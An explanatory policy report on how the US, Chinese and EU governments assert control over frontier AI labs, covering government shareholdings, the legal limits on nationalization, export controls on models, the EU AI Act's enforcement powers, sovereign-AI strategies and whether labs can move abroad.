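The Intel deal of August 2025 shows how little say a large shareholding can bring. Trump had called for Intel's chief executive to resign earlier that month and dropped the demand after meeting him. Intel was still owed $8.9 billion under federal programmes to support American chipmaking. The government paid the money in return for 433 million new shares at $20.47 each, below the market price. (Some reports give $11.1 billion, which includes $2.2 billion that Intel had already received in grants.)

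The government became Intel's largest shareholder but took no board seat and no special right to information. It also agreed to vote with Intel's board, with limited exceptions. So it has less influence over ordinary matters than an investor with a tenth of the shares usually would.

The exception is that the government may buy another 5% of Intel if the company gives up majority control of its chip-making business, as SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* explains. The price is fixed at $20 a share, so the other shareholders lose value if the market price is higher. The option works as a partial veto over giving up that control, which is the decision the government cares about most.

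Other deals gave the state more. The Pentagon invested $400 million in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, for an effective 15% stake and a ten-year right to buy more shares. The government's golden share in US Steel lets it block plant closures, among other decisions. A similar share in an AI lab could let the government veto a model's release, a sale of weights or a move abroad.

No frontier lab is publicly known to have given the US government shares, but OpenAI has offered to. *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026) relays a report that Sam Altman first raised the idea with Trump in 2025, and that officials later held preliminary talks with several AI firms about handing over equity voluntarily. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) summarises the Financial Times account of 2 July, which described a proposal for leading American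 labs to each put 5% of their equity into a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a dividend. OpenAI's contribution would have been worth $42.6 billion. The plan might need an act of Congress.

As of early July, Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake in the company, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). CoinGape reports that Trump later answered "I might" when TIME asked about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. That answer is the closest thing on record to a request to Anthropic, and it falls well short of a demand.

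Altman presents his offer as a way to share the wealth from AI. It could also win goodwill from officials, who were limiting the release of GPT-5.6 when he discussed it. A government with a 5% holding would have a financial reason to help OpenAI, and perhaps to be lenient with it. At the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI has since reportedly sought, the holding would be worth $70 billion. If an official delayed a model and the shares fell by a tenth as a result, the fund would lose $7 billion.

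### What Congress and the president could lawfully take

Congress could nationalize a lab if it compensated the owners. The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use with "just compensation", which courts usually set at the market price. OpenAI and Anthropic together would cost $3.4 trillion at the valuations they have reportedly sought, about half of what the federal government spends in a year. At Google or Meta, Congress would have to separate the AI division from the company's other businesses or buy those too.

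Taking temporary control of a company and paying its owners rent costs a government less than buying it. In December 1917 President Wilson took control of the railways under a statute Congress had passed the year before. The owners kept their shares, and the government paid them yearly, based on their average earnings before the takeover. It returned the railways in 1920. Congress could authorise temporary control of a lab in a similar way, though past earnings would be a poor basis for compensating the owners of a company whose value depends mostly on what investors expect it to earn later.

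A government can usually regulate a company without compensating it, even when the regulation makes the company less valuable. The June export order closed two of Anthropic's models, and officials offered the company no compensation. A government that mainly wants to decide what a lab releases therefore has little financial reason to buy the lab.

A president who acted without Congress would face the precedent of *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman expected a strike to stop steel production and ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's mills. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no power to seize them. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's authority must come from a statute or the Constitution, and that being commander in chief did not let Truman take private property to keep factories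 running.

Lawyers rely more on the separate opinion of Justice Robert Jackson. Jackson wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has rejected the action. Truman's power was at its weakest because Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents such a seizure power in 1947. The same would probably be true of a president who seized a frontier lab today, or at best the president's power would be uncertain, since Congress let the requisition power in the Defense Production Act lapse.

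The Selective Service Act of 1948 still lets a president take over a plant that refuses certain priority orders for military goods. Congress must have authorised buying those goods exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons programme. The law seems a poor fit for Claude and ChatGPT, which are general products with millions of civilian users, but it might fit a special military version better.

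*Youngstown* also protects a lab less than it protected the steel companies, which got their mills back in working order. Officials who occupied a lab could copy its weights in a few hours, and a judge who later ordered them out could not be certain that they had deleted every copy.

### Aschenbrenner's prediction of a government project

In *Situational Awareness*, the June 2024 essay series that includes *Lock Down the Labs*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the American state would take charge of advanced AI before the end of the decade. He expected the labs to agree to this more or less voluntarily, without the government seizing their shares. He thought their relationship with the government might resemble that of the defence contractor Lockheed Martin with the Pentagon, or that labs, cloud companies and the government might form a joint venture.

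| Period | What Aschenbrenner expected | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | Models surpass people with doctorates at solving problems, and officials start to pay attention | Models found weaknesses in cryptography that experts had missed, and the White House began reviewing releases |
| 2026–27 | The mood in Washington turns sombre, and officials ask whether they need a Manhattan Project for AI | The administration restricted models and set up two task forces, but Trump still opposed slowing AI down |
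| 2027–28 | A government project begins; a few hundred leading researchers move to a secure site | The labs remained competitors under private control, and no such project existed |
| Around 2030 | The project has a computing cluster costing about $1 trillion, and superintelligence is near or already here | Too early to judge |

His timing has been good so far. In mid-2024, few people expected that two years later a Republican administration would be deciding which customers could use a new model. He was also right that officials would act through promises that were voluntary mainly in name.

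He expected the government to organise the building of more powerful models, but in 2026 officials mostly controlled who could use models that the labs had built themselves. The Genesis Mission uses the Manhattan Project as a comparison, but it gives companies and universities access to data and doesn't merge the labs. The closest match to his secure site is the small, separate team that the NSA reportedly requested, which would work only on cryptography. His deadline for the project is still more than a year away. To meet it, Congress or the president would have to persuade or compel labs that are fierce rivals to combine, and as of December no published plan proposed that.

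### The arguments over a state project

Aschenbrenner's main argument is that private companies can't protect their weights and methods from a determined foreign intelligence service, while a government can vet staff, isolate networks and guard buildings. But the Manhattan Project had all those protections, and Soviet spies still obtained the design of the plutonium bomb. A single project would also put everything worth stealing in one place. Labs' present security is weak enough that state help would probably improve it, but officials can provide that help without owning the labs.

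A second argument concerns legitimacy and resembles the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, that elected officials should be in control. Senator Bernie Sanders adds, in a statement quoted by Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies*, that humanity should benefit from the wealth because labs trained their models on books, code and conversations that humanity produced together. This is a good reason to tax the labs or pay a public dividend, but it doesn't show that officials would run the labs well.

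A state project might also end racing between labs. Labs that fear being overtaken have reason to skimp on safety work, while a single project could stop for six months without losing customers to a domestic rival. This benefit is the hardest to achieve by other means, because competing companies can't easily agree to slow down and antitrust law may forbid it. But a single project could still race against China. In December 2024, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the think tank Forethought examined whether the West should have just one project to build human-level AI. They found the effect on racing unclear, since merging the labs could reduce competition at home and intensify it abroad.

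In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that China would see an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence as an attempt to dominate it permanently. China might then sabotage the project's data centres or start a matching programme. A private lab with the same lead might alarm China nearly as much, especially if Washington already controlled its releases, though an official project would remove any doubt about the government's purpose.

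Hadshar and Davidson considered concentrated power the clearest drawback of a single state project. A president who wanted to misuse advanced AI would need more than one company's cooperation if there were several labs, and staff at another lab could notice and object. Under a single state project, the same people would control the most capable models, the army and the classification rules that determine what the public may know. Law professor Somin (2026) makes a related point about shareholdings in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* and compares Sanders's plan with Trump's policies.

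Staffing is a more practical problem. Researchers could resign from a nationalized lab, and many of the foreign ones would struggle to get a security clearance. The Manhattan Project recruited outstanding scientists, many of them refugees, but they joined during a world war against an enemy they feared.

### Proposals for partial or gradual control

Sanders announced a bill in June 2026 to take half the stock of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and other large AI companies. PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes* reports that the government would hold voting shares and get as many board seats as the other owners, which would let it influence each company's priorities directly. A sovereign wealth fund would manage the shares for the public.

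Somin argues that taking the stock this way would violate the Fifth Amendment's compensation rule. Sanders calls the measure a 50% tax, and Congress doesn't have to compensate people for taxes. A court would have to decide whether the measure is a tax or a taking, and it might well be sceptical of a tax that a few companies must pay in voting shares.

State ownership on this scale would also give the government conflicting aims. Perticone, in *Bernie Sanders Has His Eye on AI*, notes that Sanders has also proposed a moratorium on new data centres, which would reduce the value of the shares his fund would hold. When Perticone asked how the two bills fit together, Sanders seemed stumped. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, worries that a state owner would never let the companies fail. This conflict is smaller with a 5% stake than with a 50% stake, but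 it exists whenever a government both regulates a company and profits from it. Michael has urged the administration to reject stakes altogether.

In 2024, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis described a slower path they called soft nationalization. They expected the government to add controls one at a time as AI became more important to national security, and to stop well short of full ownership if those controls were enough. The events of 2026 fit this account better than they fit a sudden takeover.

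Some Democrats have proposed a federal charter for AI companies, modelled on banking. A national bank can't operate without a charter, examiners inspect it regularly, and regulators can remove its managers or take it over if it is about to fail. A law that copied all of this could allow officials to seize a lab temporarily under conditions known in advance. That would be a much greater power than the administration has now, but it would be easier to challenge in court than an unpublished framework.

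### What the November 2026 elections change

Democrats won both the House and the Senate on 3 November 2026, flipping at least seven Republican Senate seats (Franzen, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, 2026). When the new Congress meets in January 2027, they will control the committees and can issue subpoenas, so the first effect will probably be on the information Congress can obtain. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours (National Law Review, *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, 2026). That request will be harder to ignore once they can compel testimony. Democrats could also demand the review framework that the White House has refused to publish.

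New laws are less certain. Maria Cantwell, who is likely to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and compulsory incident reports. Such a law would make much of the accord legally binding. Hashim expects Congress to go further and pass a bill early in 2027 requiring government approval of the most powerful models. He wrote the morning after the election, when projections gave Democrats up to 56 Senate seats and 261 in the House. With 56 senators, they would still need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes required to end a filibuster.

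Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump can still veto any bill. On the same projections, Democrats would need the votes of 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override him. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a strong bill because the defeat will make him doubt his advisers. National Law Review's more cautious forecast is that many proposals may not pass before the 2028 elections. That forecast seems safer for a licensing law, though Congress could attach narrower rules to the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto.

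The midterm results don't make nationalization much more likely. In June, a Republican senator responded to Sanders's plan by saying he didn't want the government involved in the private sector, and John Fetterman, a Democrat, said the plan sounded "communist" (Chalfant, 2026, *Sanders follows Trump toward government stakes in private firms*). Supporters of stricter rules have gained more than supporters of state ownership. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major state AI laws in California and Colorado, both won House seats with help from Public First, a funding group backed partly by Anthropic (NDTV Profit, *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*). Anthropic may therefore come under a licensing law that it helped bring about, with published standards and a judge to appeal to, neither of which it had in June.

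## State control of AI in China and Europe

The US government has dealt with its AI labs mostly through requests, contracts and letters to individual companies. China's government has more ways of directing its labs and has written many of them into published law. Few frontier developers are based in the European Union, so its rules mainly affect models that foreign companies offer to Europeans.

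### How the Chinese state directs AI companies

Since August 2023, companies have had to assess the security of any chatbot or other AI service that could influence public opinion, and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering it to the Chinese public. Under a technical standard, the model should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it shouldn't answer, many of them political, and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones. More than 300 services had registered by the end of 2024. The rules don't apply to organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they don't restrict a lab's research.

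China's technology export law covers more of a lab's work. Two ministries keep a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Many entries concern manufacturing, and CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), an English translation, shows that a July 2025 revision added battery production. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Beijing added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless it sold its US assets. In October 2026 the ministries proposed adding AI models.

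The Chinese state also buys small stakes with special rights, much like the US government's golden share in US Steel. In 2021 a state-backed company acquired 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese unit and appointed a director, and in 2023 newspapers reported a similar purchase in an Alibaba media subsidiary. Company registers show who owns the shares, but outsiders learn about the attached rights mostly from the press. The best-known cases involve news and video businesses, so they don't prove that the state holds such shares in the units that train models.

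Communist Party organisations operate inside private companies too. The party's constitution requires a branch wherever three or more members work, and company law requires the employer to accommodate it. In a state-owned firm, the party committee has a formal role in major decisions. In a private firm, it has no legal power to overrule the board, but it can pass on official policy and tell officials what is happening in the company. How much this matters at a particular AI lab is very hard to judge from outside.

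Beijing can also block foreign deals. In December 2025 Meta signed a deal to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Mint's *Beijing meets Alibaba & ByteDance, mulls curbing overseas access* reports that in April 2026 China's state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind the $2 billion purchase, and that broader rules on overseas transactions followed in May. It also cites a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had discussed limiting who may fund AI start-ups.

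The evidence of travel restrictions is weaker. Chinese law lets the authorities stop a citizen from leaving if they think the trip would endanger national security, but no published rule bars AI researchers as a group from leaving. The *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed people, reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The Information, also citing unnamed people, reported that some DeepSeek staff had to hand in their passports.

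The distinction between law and informal pressure matters less in China than in the United States. Anthropic won an injunction 17 days after it sued the Pentagon, but no Chinese AI company is publicly known to have challenged a similar order in court. A Chinese lab therefore has little reason to ask whether a ministry's suggestion is legally binding.

### The October 2026 export proposal

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the export catalogue. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) ("Revising the technology export catalogue, part one"), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, counts six bans and 17 licence requirements. The bans would cover AI that generates and disguises malicious code for attacks on critical infrastructure, and models trained on "core data", the state's most sensitive category.

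Companies would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that passes any of three thresholds: 10^26 calculations in training, 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten on some measure, such as performance, usage or safety. Core technology includes weights, source code, architecture and training methods. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), no released Chinese model had reached 10^26 calculations by 20 October, and the largest used about a fifth of that, but four had more than 2 trillion parameters. The top-ten test is the vaguest, because rankings disagree and a model might qualify on one narrow measure.

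The proposal treats access to a model very differently from the US export order of June 2026. Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) ("Commerce ministry explains the revised catalogue") reports that the ministry's main test is whether restricted technology leaves China. A foreigner who uses a restricted model through an API or an app does not receive the technology, so the provider would need no licence. Installing the same model on infrastructure abroad would count as an export. If the Chinese company owns the foreign servers, it could get an "automatic" licence, which the ministry describes as permission to export more or less as soon as the company reports the export.

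Automatic licences would also cover open-sourcing restricted technology, but apparently not banned technology. Anything already public through open release or academic papers would be exempt.

Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's briefing, still described it as a proposal five days later. But one part took effect immediately, on 16 October. A company must now register before it sells or licenses a listed technology to a foreign party, or before a foreign party takes control of it. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-sourcing, according to ChinaTalk.

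### Kimi K3 and the reasons for open release

Chinese labs have continued to publish very capable models. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and made its weights available for download. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises tests of its hacking ability by the British and American government institutes. On 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored higher than any earlier open-weight model. But it never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41. It also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network once in ten attempts. The strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times, though the testers had switched off safeguards that ordinary customers would face.

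Moonshot gives up revenue by releasing an open-weight model, since other companies can run it without paying for access. Webster (2026) explains in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that open release helps Chinese start-ups attract investors and recruits, as DeepSeek demonstrated in 2025. A shortage of advanced chips also makes it hard for these start-ups to serve many users while training their next model, and open release helps because users can run the current model on their own hardware.

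Publishing methods also helps Chinese labs win trust. DeepSeek, for example, published its training method for R1 in *Nature*. A lab behind the frontier probably risks less by publishing, because its strongest rivals may already know the method or have a better one. But Chinese labs usually keep their training data and code private, as ChinaTalk points out.

The Chinese state gains influence as foreigners come to rely on Chinese technology. People who build on Alibaba's Qwen models may later buy Chinese cloud services, and cheap open models put pressure on American labs' prices. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen and that Huawei markets DeepSeek's models in Africa and Latin America.

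Some observers expect Beijing to close the models because dissidents might use them. Webster doubts this, because dissidents would have to use closely monitored platforms to reach many people in China, and running the best models at full capacity can take hardware worth millions of dollars. He thinks Beijing is more likely to change its policy because of hacking aimed at Chinese targets.

### Whether Beijing has begun to limit releases

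Beijing has begun to regulate the transfer of powerful models, but there is no public evidence that it has forbidden an open-weight release. In July, The Straits Times carried a Reuters report, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), that officials had discussed restrictions with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The discussions covered both open and closed models. Later that month, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a speech but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster interprets the speech as a sign that the government had not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control.

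The registration system has let some releases through. DeepSeek and MiniMax both registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026). That article and Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026) report on the same post, from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. The state had an interest in publicising cases that would reassure the industry, so these cases don't show how it would treat a more dangerous model.

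Chinese AI companies showed signs of greater caution in November. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing its weights. Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Alibaba's decision is ambiguous because the company had already kept a top model closed in the spring, when DeepSeek and Moonshot were still publishing theirs. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* attributes that earlier choice to company strategy. The cuts to hacking ability fit the proposed export ban better, because they make a model less capable and have no obvious commercial benefit. But the companies may also have feared for their reputations, since the security firm CrowdStrike had recently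 found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Ding and Anderson don't report an order to any of these companies.

If the catalogue takes effect as drafted, a lab will normally be able to publish a strong model, but officials will get advance notice. That would let Beijing refuse a licence before the weights left China if it later decided to restrict publication. In the meantime, labs have a reason to publish quickly, since the draft exempts technology that is already public.

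### What the EU can demand of general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, including foreign ones. Since August 2025 developers of new general-purpose models have had to document how they built them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

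The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts, if the documents don't settle whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk. For an evaluation, it can require access through an API or to the source code. Article 93 lets it require a developer to fix a problem, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can contest the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

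The EU AI Act exempts models made solely for scientific research, and it doesn't cover research and testing before a model goes on the market. Open-source developers can skip some of the documentation if they publish the weights, architecture and usage information, but this exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The largest Chinese models, trained with about 2 × 10^25 calculations, are above the Act's threshold for systemic risk and would lose the exemption even if their weights were open.

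A company that gives weights away as part of its business still places a product on the EU market. The Commission could order it to withdraw the weights, though that would not recover copies people had already downloaded. The Act gives the Commission no power to stop a lab from publishing a paper. (The EU does have separate export rules, which the Dutch government applied to Fouchier's influenza manuscript.)

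| How the technology gets out | China's 2026 proposal | US practice in 2026 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published paper | Exempt once public | Outside the export rules | Not covered |
| Open weights | Automatic licence if restricted; exempt once public | Outside the export rules | Product duties, lighter for smaller models |
| Weights licensed to one foreign company | Licence if restricted | Usually free, unless Commerce sends a letter | Product duties if the model is offered in the EU |
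| Access through an API | No licence | Licence required for two Anthropic models in June | Product duties if the model is offered in the EU |

European officials can remove a model from sale in Europe but have no say over who uses it elsewhere. According to RUSI, the main difference from Washington is that the EU's powers rest on a published statute, while the American review uses a classified threshold. RUSI also reports that labs are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is also their regulator, and that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining the term.

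### What the June order meant for America's allies

The Commission can demand to examine a model, but it can't make an American company keep supplying one. In early June, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos after weeks of negotiations. The EU lost that access days later because of the export order, according to Chatham House. European leaders met Trump and Amodei at a G7 summit that month, but according to RUSI they didn't discuss the order. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

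Customers who used Anthropic's models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time as direct customers, because the order applied to the developer. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that ordinary contingency plans didn't cover the case where a healthy supplier is legally unable to serve its customers.

Britain has long experience in AI research but no frontier lab of its own (DeepMind belongs to Google), so it was in the same position as everyone else. The UK government has committed £2 billion to expanding public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. Its largest AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while one frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. After the June order, a group of companies including BAE Systems announced that it would help design a "fully sovereign frontier AI model" for Britain.

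### The case for sovereign AI, and its cost

Woodward and Rogoyski's August 2026 paper, from the University of Surrey, starts from three premises: frontier models are becoming important to cyber defence, a foreign government can cut off access to them, and attackers will get similar abilities anyway through open weights or misuse of commercial accounts. A country without its own models could therefore face AI-assisted attacks while its defenders had no access to the best tools.

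They conclude that such a country still shouldn't try to build a frontier model. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI, and the cost of leading training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. The country could afford to reproduce last year's model, but would have to keep spending more just to stay a year behind. They recommend that it buy several cheaper kinds of protection instead.

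| What a country buys | Rough cost | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Its own servers, running open or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Continued service if a foreign supplier cuts access |
| Legal control of its data | Modest, mainly for legal work and institutions | Less foreign access to sensitive information |
| An open model adapted to its language | Under $10 million per model | A service that the market may neglect |
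| Independent testing and skilled staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | The ability to judge and run models |
| A frontier-scale cluster of 100,000 chips (not recommended) | $3–5 billion | Enough computing to try to compete, if it can also find the power and researchers |

They also advise governments to use at least two independent suppliers, practise switching to a local model, and negotiate for advance notice of future restrictions and exemptions from them. Small countries could share computing centres. Countries that produce frontier models should publish their criteria for restriction and keep access open for allied defenders.

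The June order is strong evidence for the second premise, but the first is weaker. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software, and that much of the evidence on AI-run attacks comes from Anthropic's reports about misuse of its own model. They think a poor country would gain more security today by fixing those failings than by training models. This supports fixing them before spending on the cheaper items in the table.

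They argue that June was more than a brief accident, even though Fable 5 returned in under three weeks, because governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works. They compare frontier AI with satellite navigation, where the possibility that Washington would deny access to GPS helped persuade Europe to build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. The comparison supports their view that promises of access won't fully reassure allies. But Galileo gave Europe a lasting replacement, whereas a national AI model would start falling behind as soon as it was finished.

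Their plan depends heavily on open-weight models, and the strongest ones are mostly Chinese. China may restrict future releases, and in July there were reports that Washington was considering limits on the use of Chinese models. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies published a statement defending open weights. Because of these possible restrictions, Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries to store the weights themselves rather than rely on a hosting site. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, 64 would cost around $2 million, so even a small state could afford to keep one copy running. Serving a whole government would take many more chips.

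### Whether a lab can move to another country

A lab that moved abroad because it objected to its government's demands would have to export its weights and methods, and the US Commerce Department could require a licence for the transfer. If only some of its researchers moved, those who stayed would also be exporting technology whenever they shared controlled methods with their colleagues overseas.

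A lab that moved to London or Paris would also have trouble getting the thousands of chips it needs. Nvidia is an American company, and US export rules also cover many chips that factories in Taiwan make with American technology. The lab could rent computing power instead, but the largest cloud companies are American. Even the United Arab Emirates, which has far more money to spend than most countries, accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a plan to build a five-gigawatt AI campus.

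Washington has also begun to restrict overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing to companies headquartered in China, so renting servers in another country is no longer a reliable way for those companies to get around American chip controls. The Commerce rule took effect on 19 November, and VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some operators must obtain permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. A person familiar with Moonshot said that the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if the company lost all its overseas computing.

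Moving its headquarters abroad might not free a Chinese lab from Beijing's control. The company Manus had already relocated to Singapore when China reversed its sale to Meta. The October registration rule now applies whenever a foreign entity takes control of listed technology in China, and ChinaTalk concludes that a company would remain under Chinese jurisdiction even if it moved its legal home. Founders and engineers with families in China have a further reason to obey the Chinese government.

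An American lab that moved abroad would probably have to answer to two governments. Anthropic's backers Amazon and Google, for example, would remain subject to US law wherever Anthropic was based. The lab would presumably still want American customers, so the US government could threaten its sales. The host government would have powers too. British ministers, for instance, can block acquisitions or attach conditions to them on national security grounds.

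Researchers can move more easily than companies. In 2023 three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris, and it became one of Europe's leading AI developers. A new lab has no export-controlled weights to move, and its founders can use whatever is already public, though their former employers may hold them to confidentiality agreements. The founders would avoid direct orders from the country they left, but to train a frontier model they would still have to buy or rent chips that the US government can restrict.
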